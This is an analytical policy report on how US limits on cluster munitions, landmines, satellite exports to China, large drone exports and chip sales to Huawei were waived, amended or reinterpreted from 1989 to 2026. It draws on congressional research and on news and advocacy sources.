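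The policy relied heavily on the military to police itself. Each service was to verify the failure rates of its own weapons, according to a leaked US diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, and there is no known public count of the commanders' approvals. The services also had to start removing surplus cluster munitions from their active stocks by June 2009, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research project run by campaigners against the weapons. The Cluster Munition Coalition, another campaign group, described the policy as "unrestricted use for another decade" in *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008). This was an overstatement, because a commander had to approve the use of the less reliable weapons, but the policy did keep most of the stockpile available for ten more years.

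### How the deadline disappeared

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy with one that has no deadline. The military keeps its existing cluster munitions until it has enough improved ones to replace them, and combatant commanders can approve the use of the old ones in the meantime.

The Pentagon amended the 2008 requirement before the 1% limit on use took effect. The requirement allowed no waiver, so once the Pentagon decided it still needed the old weapons, it could only break the rule or change it. A rule that allowed waivers might have lasted longer, because the Pentagon could have kept the 2018 deadline and required a senior civilian to justify each departure from it.

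Combatant commanders had held the authority to approve use since 2008, but it was due to lapse at the end of 2018. The 2017 policy left that authority with them and removed the end date.

It is less clear when commanders may use that authority. The Congressional Research Service says in its summary that they may use the less reliable munitions "in extreme situations to meet immediate warfighting demands". But its detailed account of the memo applies that condition to commanders' power to accept transfers of munitions that don't meet the standard. The detailed account leaves decisions about use to the commanders and mentions no condition for them. If it is right, the 2017 policy is looser than usually described.

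The Pentagon had serious military reasons to keep the weapons. US officials said in 2008 that cluster munitions made up as much as half of some Army and Marine units' artillery and rocket support. Shanahan and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, argued that the military needed them for a possible war with North Korea. Officials also warned that an army without cluster munitions would fire far more ordinary shells and rockets, which could destroy more of the surrounding infrastructure. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, called the new policy a "stop-gap measure" that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap".

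The government was partly responsible for the gap. In his memo, Shanahan blamed "several years of budgets that under-invested in replacement systems". He told the services to start or continue paying for replacements in their 2019 budgets, more than ten years after Gates set the deadline. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a service that doubts a deadline has less reason to spend on preparing for it, and its lack of preparation then becomes the reason for dropping the deadline. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were competing for the same money.

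The 2008 policy had some lasting effect on what the military bought. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose submunitions failed up to 5% of the time, and it planned to buy 4,896 alternative warheads in fiscal year 2024. The Air Force acquired cluster bombs that met the 1% standard. The 2017 policy still restricts new purchases, but it accepts munitions that either meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

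### The waiver for Ukraine

Since fiscal year 2010, Congress's annual spending laws have separately barred the US from transferring cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1% to other countries. The recipient must also agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians are present or normally live. The Pentagon could not change these limits because they were set by statute, but an older statute allowed the President to set them aside.

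The Biden administration did so on 7 July 2023, using two sections of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Section 506(a)(1) lets the President send weapons from US stocks in an "unforeseen emergency". Section 614(a)(1) lets the President provide aid regardless of certain legal limits if doing so is "important to the security interests of the United States". President Biden delegated both powers to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who the same day authorised up to $800 million in weapons under the first section and up to $122 million in aid free of those limits under the second. The weapons included artillery shells loaded with submunitions.

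This was a waiver in the strict sense. A named official set the limit aside for one country, up to a fixed sum, and sent Congress a written justification, while the limit stayed in force for everyone else. The authority passed from the President to the Secretary of State.

The standard for giving the weapons away was fairly easy to meet, and lower than the standard for selling them. Sales fall under a neighbouring clause, section 614(a)(2), which requires the President to find that a sale is "vital" to US national security interests. According to the Congressional Research Service, in January 2021 Biden delegated to Blinken the decision on whether up to $6.8 million in sales of cluster-munition technology to South Korea met that standard.

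The first waiver led to many more. The Congressional Research Service lists thirteen announcements or notices to Congress covering cluster munitions for Ukraine between July 2023 and 2 December 2024, and twelve of them relied on section 614. The last five came within seven weeks and covered up to $252 million in total. These figures are for decisions rather than deliveries, and it was unclear whether some of the shells had been sent.

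The waiver had become routine, judging by its repeated renewal. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in July 2023 that the US would supply the shells until factories could make enough ordinary ones, which could take "months". The waiver notices were still arriving almost seventeen months later. There is no matching count of refusals, so nobody outside the government can calculate a waiver rate. Ukraine reportedly began asking for cluster munitions in the second half of 2022, so the administration held back for at least six months before it agreed. The legal limit may have contributed to that delay, but worries about civilians and allies' reactions may have too.

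Congress made little effort to defend its own limit. On 13 July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against a ban on sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. In Lohmann's terms, Congress was the audience with the most power, and it had signalled that the waiver would carry no audience cost.

Congress did not always learn much from the notices either. The five notices from October to December 2024 gave a maximum value but no other details of the weapons. The only transfer that did not use section 614 was of long-range missiles carrying submunitions, in September 2023. The public announcement mentioned artillery shells but not the missiles, and the administration did not confirm that it had sent them until October, when Ukraine was reported to have fired them at two Russian-held airfields. A separate Pentagon programme for Ukraine funded the transfer, and it is unclear how this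 satisfied the 1% limit.

The 2017 amendment had also made the transfers easier. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2008 policy would have barred the Pentagon from transferring the less reliable munitions after 2018. The amendment allowed any transfer that US law permitted. By 2023, only the spending law remained of the two limits, and it could be waived.

#### The disputed failure rate

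Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's top policy official, said that five tests between 1998 and 2020 showed the shells had a failure rate below 2.35%. That ceiling is more than twice the legal limit of 1%. Clearance specialists estimate a failure rate of 10% to 30% for US cluster munitions in general. Their estimate comes from real battlefields, where old submunitions can land in mud or catch in trees.

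The administration argued that Ukraine needed cluster munitions because it was running short of ordinary shells in the middle of a counteroffensive, and neither the US nor its allies could make enough. Russia had used cluster munitions since the start of its invasion. Ukraine would also be firing the shells on its own territory, so its government had good reason to limit the harm to civilians. It promised in writing not to fire them in "civilian-populated urban environments", and it agreed to record where it used them and clear those areas after the war.

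These arguments are serious because Ukraine, which asked for the shells, would also have to live with the duds. But Ukraine's promise was weaker than the condition Congress had set, which would also have protected villages and farms. A government fighting for survival may also accept a danger that will fall largely on people who are now children.

### Four rewrites of the landmine policy

The US has never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines, the kind designed to be set off by a person. US policy on these mines has changed repeatedly since 2014.

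| Date | What changed | Kind of change | Who could approve US use of antipersonnel mines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Obama administration banned their use outside the Korean Peninsula | Amendment, with an exception for Korea | Nobody outside Korea |
| January 2020 | The Trump administration lifted the ban | Amendment | Combatant commanders, anywhere |
| June 2022 | The Biden administration restored the ban | Amendment, with an exception for Korea | Nobody outside Korea |
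| Late 2024 | The Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine | Waiver in effect | No change |
| December 2025 | The second Trump administration lifted the ban again | Amendment | Combatant commanders, anywhere |

The Korea exception was narrow and stable. It covered one place where the US expected it might need mines, and it let nobody add others. Using antipersonnel mines anywhere else would have required the President to change the policy or set it aside. President Trump cancelled the policy in 2020, and the White House said its restrictions could put US forces at a "severe disadvantage" in a conflict.

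The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) then moved the decision from the President, past the Secretary of Defense, to the combatant commanders. They could authorise mines "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and had to notify the Secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. A Defense Department official, asked what made a circumstance exceptional, replied that "war is exceptional". On that reading, the standard rules out almost nothing, since commanders rarely want mines in peacetime.

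The 2020 policy kept one substantial limit, a ban on US forces using persistent mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely. Every mine had to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that would disable it if the self-destruct mechanism failed. Pentagon officials put the chance of a mine staying active past its set time at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). FCNL (2021, since updated), a Quaker lobbying group, reports that experts dispute such claims and say the mechanisms often fail.

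The Biden administration began a review in April 2021 and restored the ban in June 2022. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, it also promised not to develop, produce or acquire antipersonnel mines, and to export them only in limited circumstances.

In November 2024 the same administration agreed to give Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and it approved a second batch twelve days later. It treated the transfers as a limited exception, but FCNL says the 2022 policy had clearly banned them, so in practice this was a waiver for one country. The transfers also ended a 32-year halt to US exports of antipersonnel mines. Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty and broke it by accepting the mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that survivors of mines and other explosive remnants joined a protest against the decision that month in Cambodia, at a conference where the treaty's members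 were reviewing its progress.

### The December 2025 memo

On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo announcing that President Trump had rescinded the 2022 policy. According to an Amnesty International USA press release, a news report first made the memo public on 19 December.

The memo, issued as Department of War (2025) under the Pentagon's new name, includes an interim policy that took effect immediately. Much of it repeats the 2020 text. It has no geographic limits, and combatant commanders again decide when to use mines, under the same trigger standard and with the same notice to the Secretary afterwards. Neither policy requires anyone to tell Congress or the American public that a commander has approved the use of mines. The interim policy calls for advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and keeps the ban on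 using persistent mines and the 30-day limit.

Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026, but none appears to have been published. The interim policy has no fixed end date and stays in force until he signs a new one.

According to the memo, mines stop enemy forces from outflanking defenders and channel them into places where US firepower can hit them, so US forces need fewer troops and less ammunition. Several countries close to Russia have reached similar conclusions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland took formal steps in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and officials in three of them have said they plan to make mines again. The argument is strong for a small country facing a much larger army, but weaker for an expeditionary force that may leave its mines behind in another country.

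Mines mainly harm civilians. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). About 84% were civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Global Landmine Casualties Hit a 5-Year High* (2026). Myanmar's civil war and the situation in Syria drove much of that total, so it doesn't measure the effect of US policy. Opponents of the memo worry more about its effect on other governments. Amnesty International USA argues that the memo erodes the wider prohibition and makes the US and its partners less safe.

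### Mines in Iran

The US appears to have used landmines in Iran less than four months after the memo. On 26 March 2026, about a month into the US-Israeli war with Iran, photographs of American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz appeared online. Four munitions experts identified the mines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The US is the only party to the war known to have the Gator system that scatters them. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) found a part on one mine showing that it came from an air-dropped bomb. Iranian state media reported at least one death. The mines lay about three miles from a ballistic missile site, and experts thought they might have been meant to keep mobile launchers from reaching it.

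The US military command for the region declined to comment. A week later it released photographs of F-16 fighters on operations over the region, each with four cluster bombs under its wings. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) linked these bombs to the Gator mines. Together this is good evidence that US forces dropped the mines, but it is not an official admission.

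It is less clear whether the 2022 policy, which Hegseth had rescinded, would have banned these mines. It covered antipersonnel mines, and the photographs show only anti-tank ones. But Gator bombs often carry both kinds, and the policy would have banned a mixed load everywhere except Korea. According to Common Dreams, Amael Kotlarski of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told investigators that there might be antipersonnel mines that nobody had found yet.

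Under the interim policy, nobody needed a waiver for either kind, because both self-destruct. The regional commander could have approved their use and told Hegseth afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), a letter to Hegseth, asked whether US forces had dropped antipersonnel mines and what the current policy was. It requested a reply by 17 April, but none appears to be public. While the ban was in force, US use of antipersonnel mines outside Korea would have needed a decision by the President. Since its repeal, a combatant commander can approve such use, and the policy requires notice of the approval only within the Pentagon.

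### How much restraint the limits produced

People often take the long period in which the US used almost no landmines as evidence that restraint worked. Before 2026, the last known US use of scatterable anti-tank mines was in the 1991 Gulf War. The last known use of an antipersonnel mine was in Afghanistan in 2002, when special operations troops laid mines while waiting for a helicopter.

The bans cannot explain most of that restraint. They were in force for only about nine of the 24 years between the Afghan case and the mines in Iran. The US went twelve years without a known use before the first ban, and had none between 2020 and 2022, when commanders were free to approve one. For much of the period US forces were fighting insurgents and patrolling roads, so they had little need for minefields. International disapproval of the weapon may also have mattered. The bans probably reinforced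 an existing habit, and there is no known case of a commander who wanted antipersonnel mines and went without them because of a ban.

The evidence on cluster munitions is weaker still. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials said that the US had not used them since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the source is a briefing from May 2008, a month before Gates signed the policy, so the statement is not evidence of what the policy achieved.

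Limits on buying, exporting and storing the weapons have held up better than limits on using them. The Army stopped buying one unreliable warhead, and the halt on exporting antipersonnel mines lasted 32 years, through several changes of president. These limits changed what the US and its allies had in their arsenals, which takes years to reverse, while a new memo can restore permission to use a weapon in a day.

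The 2025 memo loosened one such limit. Under the 2020 policy, the services had to keep destroying any persistent mines left in storage. Hegseth's interim policy lets them destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work, even though US forces still may not use persistent mines in combat. If a later secretary allows their use, any that remain will be ready.

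## What became of older US export limits on satellites and large drones?

Between 1989 and 1998, US presidents waived a ban on satellite exports to China for 20 projects and refused very few. The waivers stopped after a scandal over American help for Chinese rockets, when Congress began to require detailed reasons. The US loosened its limits on exporting large drones without using waivers. Officials tried to amend the international guidelines behind those limits, failed to get every other government to agree, and then reinterpreted the guidelines in 2020 and again in 2025.

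### The satellite ban and the "national interest"

In the late 1980s China began offering to launch satellites for foreign customers, and American companies built many of those satellites. Sending one to China for launch counted as an export, even if its owner was Australian or Swedish. It also carried a security risk, because China's Long March rockets were closely related to its intercontinental ballistic missiles, and advice that made the rockets more reliable might do the same for the missiles.

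After the Chinese government's deadly crackdown on pro-democracy demonstrators at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China and export licences for satellites to be launched there. Congress wrote these measures into law in February 1990, in section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act. The President could lift them by reporting to Congress either that China had made enough progress on human rights or that lifting them was in the "national interest". Presidents used the national interest ground for every satellite waiver, so they never had to report that China had made progress on human rights.

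Under this standard, which Rennack ranks as the easiest to meet, a President doesn't have to establish any particular fact. Jobs at a satellite factory, better relations with Beijing or a bargain over missiles could all justify a waiver, and nobody could prove the President wrong. A standard such as "essential to national security interests" would at least exclude waivers with purely commercial benefits.

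Presidents also did not have to explain their waivers. In *Message to the Congress on Satellite Exports to China*, Clinton (1996) waived the ban for the Chinasat project in a single sentence that cited his legal authority and said the waiver was in the national interest, without giving a reason.

### Thirteen waivers for twenty projects

Kan (2003), in *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers Under U.S. Satellite Export Policy*, a report for Congress, lists every waiver up to that year.

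| Date | President | Waivers | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 1989 | Bush | 1 | Asiasat-1 |
| 30 April 1991 | Bush | 1 | Aussat (later Optus), Freja |
| 11 September 1992 | Bush | 1 | Asiasat-2, Apstar, Intelsat-708, Starsat, AfriStar, Dongfanghong-3 |
| 2 July 1993 | Clinton | 1 | Iridium, Intelsat-8 |
| 13 July 1994 | Clinton | 1 | Echostar |
| 6 February 1996 | Clinton | 3 | Mabuhay, Chinastar-1, Chinasat-7 |
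| 23 June 1996 | Clinton | 1 | Asia Pacific Mobile Telecommunications (APMT) |
| 9 July 1996 | Clinton | 1 | Globalstar |
| 19 November 1996 | Clinton | 1 | Fengyun-1 |
| 23 November 1996 | Clinton | 1 | Sinosat-1 |
| 18 February 1998 | Clinton | 1 | Chinasat-8 |

Diamond (1998), in *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China*, instead counts nine waivers under Bush and eleven under Clinton, which matches the number of projects in the table. Bush signed only three waivers, but one of them covered six projects, while Clinton usually signed a separate waiver for each project. Clinton therefore looks more than three times as permissive as Bush when waivers are counted, but about the same when projects are counted. Bush also approved his nine projects in less than three years.

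The first of the thirteen waivers came two months before section 902 became law and relied on a spending act. The other twelve were made under section 902. The first waiver, issued in 1989, also covered Australia's Aussat satellites, but Bush had to waive section 902 for them in 1991, and the table counts them only under 1991.

The kind of project granted a waiver changed more than the number. China was the listed user of one of Bush's nine projects and five of Clinton's eleven, all five from 1996 onwards. In 1991 Bush had justified his waiver for the Australian and Swedish satellites partly by saying that China would not be using them. The 1998 waiver was for what Loral, the manufacturer, called the most powerful satellite China had ever bought. The standard for granting a waiver had not changed, but it was now being used to approve projects much closer to what the ban was meant to stop.

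### How often presidents refused

The record contains one clear refusal while presidents were granting waivers. On the day he cleared the Australian and Swedish satellites, Bush refused to license American parts for Dongfanghong-3, a Chinese communications satellite, citing "serious proliferation concerns". He waived the ban for the same satellite less than 18 months later. If the refusal and the later waiver are counted as separate decisions, presidents approved 20 of 21 known requests up to February 1998, or 95%.

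Three later projects may have needed a waiver but did not get one. Satellite control software was awaiting a decision in early 1999. The companies behind Apstar-5 moved its launch from China to a California-based firm, presumably because they had no US licence to launch it from China. APR-3, a French-built satellite with American parts, seems to have been abandoned. Including all three lowers the waiver rate to 20 of 24, or 83%.

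Both figures are far above half, so the US usually gave permission, though they leave out any manufacturer that never applied. Separate sanctions over China's missile sales also blocked most satellite exports from June 1991 to March 1992.

A presidential waiver on national interest grounds did not guarantee an export, because the manufacturer still needed a licence. Clinton waived the ban for APMT in 1996, but his administration denied the licence in February 1999 over concerns that the Chinese military would be the real user. The State and Defense Departments had opposed the export, while the Commerce Department had supported it. Chinasat-8 got its waiver in 1998, but the State Department stopped the project in January 2001 by returning Loral's licence application without acting on it.

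### Loral, Hughes and the Cox Committee

The scandal grew out of failed launches. A Long March rocket exploded in January 1995 while carrying a satellite built by Hughes, another American manufacturer. In February 1996 a second explosion destroyed Intelsat-708, a Loral satellite that Bush had cleared in 1992. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral led a review by several satellite companies, including Hughes. The reviewers sent Chinese officials a draft report before the State Department had seen it. The Justice Department began a criminal investigation in 1997.

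Clinton signed the Chinasat-8 waiver while that investigation was under way. His national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told him that the State Department recommended it and the Defense Department agreed. Berger also passed on the Justice Department's warning that a waiver for Loral could seriously harm any prosecution. Clinton signed six days later. The "national interest" standard let him decide how much weight to give that warning.

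In April 1998 the New York Times reported on the investigation, the waiver and the political donations of Loral's chairman, who was reportedly the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. An internal Justice Department memo reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision.

In June the House of Representatives voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report that December and released a declassified version in May 1999. The Cox Committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China rocket expertise without the required licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help with future missiles.

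The Senate Intelligence Committee was more cautious. It found no evidence of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information would let China improve its missiles. The companies denied breaking the law, but Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

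The waivers had authorised the launches that brought American engineers and Chinese rocket makers together, but not the advice at the centre of the scandal. Each failed launch gave both sides a reason to share what they knew.

### What Congress changed, and why the waivers stopped

Congress acted before the Cox Committee had finished. The House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China outright, but the defence act Clinton signed in October 1998 did not include an outright ban and kept the "national interest" standard. Senator Tim Hutchinson had proposed replacing that standard with "vital national security interest", but his amendment never came to a vote.

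Congress instead tightened disclosure by requiring a detailed justification for each satellite waiver, covering 13 security and economic topics. Before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, the President also had to certify that it would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. The act returned satellite licensing to the State Department, effective March 1999. Clinton had moved it to the Commerce Department in 1996, overruling his Secretary of State.

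No President issued another satellite waiver between February 1998 and October 2003, and it isn't possible to separate the likely causes from the record. In terms of the worked model, the new justification made a waiver more burdensome to use, which may have discouraged presidents from granting one. But the State Department also suspended the processing of satellite licences for China in February 2000, and new missile sanctions blocked the exports from September 2001. Demand fell too, with commercial launches worldwide dropping from 40 in 1998 to 16 in 2001. Anyone preparing a waiver in 1999 would also have remembered the scandal over the last one.

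Old waivers continued to permit launches because they had no end date. China was still launching satellites for Iridium, a satellite phone network, in June 1999, almost six years after Clinton cleared the project. A count of new waivers would have missed those launches.

Manufacturers said they lost business under the stricter system. Their trade association reported that the American share of orders for one major class of commercial satellite fell from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000, and blamed the State Department's controls. Congress's auditors found that the State and Commerce Departments took similar amounts of time to process licences, which weakens the complaint about delay but doesn't address the complaint that foreign customers had come to see American suppliers as unreliable.

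### Did launches persuade China to limit missile sales?

US officials defended the waivers as a way to influence China's missile exports. According to Diamond, a launch could be worth $40 million to $100 million, which gave Beijing something to lose. In October 1994 China promised not to export certain ground-to-ground missiles, and the United States agreed to lift sanctions it had imposed the year before. By 1998 US officials agreed that China had sold no complete missiles of the most sensitive kind since the promise, though it had reportedly kept sending components to Iran and Pakistan.

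In March 1998 the administration offered China a larger bargain. It would issue a blanket waiver for future satellite launches and raise the launch quota if China fully adopted international missile controls and ended missile cooperation with Iran. China refused. According to a US official, China valued its missile trade for political reasons and objected that the United States sold missiles and long-range bombers to anyone it wished.

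The incentive argument has some support, but mostly from periods when the United States withheld launches. China promised in 1992 and 1994 to limit missile exports while separate missile sanctions were in force, and the United States lifted those sanctions in return. Presidents almost never refused a Tiananmen waiver, so the waivers could have added little pressure.

Officials also weakened the missile sanctions by reinterpreting them. After August 1993, the State Department argued that the sanctions blocked all satellite licences, while the Commerce Department argued that they blocked none. Hughes and other manufacturers lobbied for Commerce's reading. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites, and that July Clinton issued a Tiananmen waiver for Echostar while the missile sanctions were still in force.

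### The strong presumption against exporting large drones

The missile controls in these negotiations came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other governments founded in 1987. It now has 35 members. The regime is voluntary, and each government applies its guidelines through its own export laws.

The MTCR guidelines are strictest for Category I, which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. They set a "strong presumption to deny" these exports and allow them only on "rare occasions", with binding assurances from the buyer's government. They also bar exports of factories for making Category I systems until further notice. Category II covers less sensitive systems and parts, and governments have more freedom to approve exports of them.

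The guidelines resemble a rule with a built-in waiver. The exporting government can waive the rule in rare cases, given the right assurances, and the decision is left to its "sole and sovereign judgement". The guidelines also exempt manned aircraft, so an F-16 fighter is outside the regime, while a large drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper falls within Category I.

In 2018 the United States proposed an amendment to the Missile Technology Control Regime that would have treated slower Category I drones as Category II. Ford (2020), the State Department official responsible for the policy, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the 500 kg and 300 km limits, which date from the 1980s, now covered drones that posed little risk of delivering a nuclear weapon. Countries outside the regime could sell such drones freely, and they took less care over who bought them. But the regime works by consensus,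 so one member could block a change, and more than two years of talks failed.

### How the United States reinterpreted the rule

On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the President would use "national discretion" to treat certain Category I drones that could not exceed 800 km/h as Category II. For US exports, this had much the same effect as the failed amendment would have had. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones affected.

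Ford defended the change by pointing out that a presumption can be overcome. Courts presume defendants innocent but can still convict them, and the US government applies a presumption of denial to many exports to the Chinese company Huawei but can still approve them. Ford said officials would still review every drone sale, demand assurances and refuse any sale they thought was meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Cruise missiles and advanced combat drones would stay under the strong presumption of denial.

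The comparison with criminal trials is weaker than it looks, because a court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, while the administration overcame the presumption against export for a whole class of drones before considering any particular buyer. Officials could still refuse a sale, but they no longer had to find that it was a rare case before approving it. Ford was right that the guidelines leave the decision to each government, but they give much less support for setting the presumption aside by category, which is why the United States had first asked for an amendment.

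The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department would review requests for drones much as it reviews those for manned fighter aircraft.

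| Period | How US officials treat a Reaper | How they treat a drone faster than 800 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2020 | Category I, with a strong presumption to deny | The same |
| From July 2020 | As if in Category II, case by case | Category I, with a strong presumption to deny |
| From September 2025 | Like a fighter aircraft, case by case | Apparently like a fighter aircraft |

The last entry is uncertain because the State Department's announcement referred to unmanned systems in general, while CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* says only certain drones are exempt from the presumption.

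The 2025 reading is harder to reconcile with the guidelines than the 2020 one. In 2020 officials used discretion the guidelines give them, but in 2025 they treated drones like manned aircraft, even though the guidelines exempt manned aircraft and list drones as controlled systems.

There is still a reasonable policy case for the change. A Reaper is more like a slow aircraft than a ballistic missile. The Congressional Research Service notes that two studies by the research organisation RAND played down the danger of countries turning drones into cruise missiles. A US official told Reuters that the new policy would stop America from ceding the market to Turkey and China.

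Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that if members relaxed the rule for drones because armies now used them in ordinary warfare, they could later make the same argument for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. CSIS has since argued for something close to that, describing the selective spread of more capable American missiles and drones as part of the solution and calling for more radical reform.

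Some US rules still use the old threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) lets companies send certain long-range civil drones to close allies without an individual licence, but excludes any that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The bureau expected this and a related change to reduce licence applications by 30 a year. Because the bureau amended its rules publicly, outsiders can see what it exempted and roughly how much trade the exemption covers.

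### Sales after the new readings

It is hard to say how many drone sales the new readings made possible. Reuters (2025) reported that the second one would allow an expected sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia, which had asked for them that spring. By 2026 General Atomics had signed $12 billion in deals for the MQ-9B, a newer version of the drone, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. That total could include sales that the old reading would also have allowed, since the United States has exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime.

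The 2020 reading did not open every market, because officials still refused some sales for other reasons. Five years later, Reuters described the United Arab Emirates and some Eastern European countries as still struggling to buy the best American drones. The United States was also withholding large drones from Ukraine because it feared Russia might capture the technology.

Nobody outside the government can calculate a waiver rate for these drones. Each satellite waiver had a date, a project and a President's signature, but since 2020 officials have been able to approve a Reaper sale without deciding whether it is one of the rare occasions the guidelines allow. Even a complete list of sales would therefore not show which ones would have been blocked under the old reading of the guidelines.

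## How much trade passed through the exceptions to controls on Huawei and AI chips?

In just over five months from November 2020, the US Commerce Department approved almost $103 billion of exports to two blacklisted Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC. In the six months from December 2025, it approved the export of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China. Both figures are upper limits on what was shipped. Suppliers seldom ship everything a licence allows, officials later cancelled some of Huawei's licences, and in 2026 the Chinese government kept most of the AI chips out of the mainland. The department treats licensing figures as confidential, and outsiders mostly depend on what Congress releases.

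### How the Entity List works

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that US officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, publishes it. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

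Suppliers can still trade with a listed company, but they need a licence to send it anything the listing covers, which often includes ordinary items they could otherwise ship freely. For some listed companies, the requirement extends to goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

An exporter applies to the bureau, which asks the Defense, State and Energy departments for recommendations. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official who chairs a joint committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the President. Commerce therefore has a lot of influence over most decisions, although it also promotes American business.

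The Bureau of Industry and Security sets a review policy for each kind of license application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application without that presumption. Neither policy dictates the result, and part of the difference between them is that fewer companies apply when they expect a refusal. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and officials expected 100 more applications a year as a result.

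Officials can also return an application without acting on it. The exporter still has no licence, but the bureau doesn't record a denial.

### Huawei's temporary licence

Huawei makes phones and telecoms network equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security put it and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, after US prosecutors had charged it with evading sanctions on Iran. Four days later, the bureau's *Temporary General License* (2019) restored part of the old trade. Despite its name, the licence worked as an exception, because suppliers could rely on it without applying. It covered the upkeep of existing networks and phones, and the sharing of information about security flaws. Some rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment and could not replace it quickly.

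| Decision | New end date | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 19 August 2019 | 91 |
| August 2019 | 18 November 2019 | 91 |
| November 2019 | 16 February 2020 | 90 |
| February 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 45 |
| March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 44 |
| May 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 90 |

The introduction to the first notice gave the end date as 14 August, but the bureau's first extension replaced a date of 19 August.

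The bureau renewed the three-month licence five times, so it lasted almost fifteen months. It did eventually end, although repeated renewal is one sign that an exception has become routine. The trade journal AJOT reported that, with the last renewal, the Commerce Department warned that it might eliminate the licence after 13 August and told companies to start assessing how that would affect them. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2020), the bureau then replaced the licence with a more limited permanent authorisation and listed 38 more Huawei affiliates. The new authorisation covers security research on existing networks.

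The restriction grew while the exception lasted, and by November 2019 the licence applied to 114 Huawei affiliates, according to a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance (2019). Nobody outside the government knows how much trade took place under the licence, since suppliers did not have to apply to use it. The amount was probably modest, because the licence did not cover parts for new phones or networks, which required individual licences.

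### What Congress found in 2021

Before August 2020, chipmakers abroad could still supply Huawei in some cases even if they used American technology. The rule that ended the temporary licence that month also required a licence for nearly all such chips, with case-by-case review for items that could support only 4G or older equipment. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, received a licence to sell Huawei 4G chips in November 2020.

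In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence figures for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. The figures also covered suppliers to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which the bureau had put on the Entity List in December 2020.

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licences approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value approved | More than $61 billion | More than $41 billion |
| Share of applications approved | 67% to 70% | About 90% |

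The values and the higher Huawei percentage come from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* counts 113 approvals out of 169 applications, or 67%, while the Deccan Herald gives 69%. The percentages may differ because the sources treat applications without a final answer differently.

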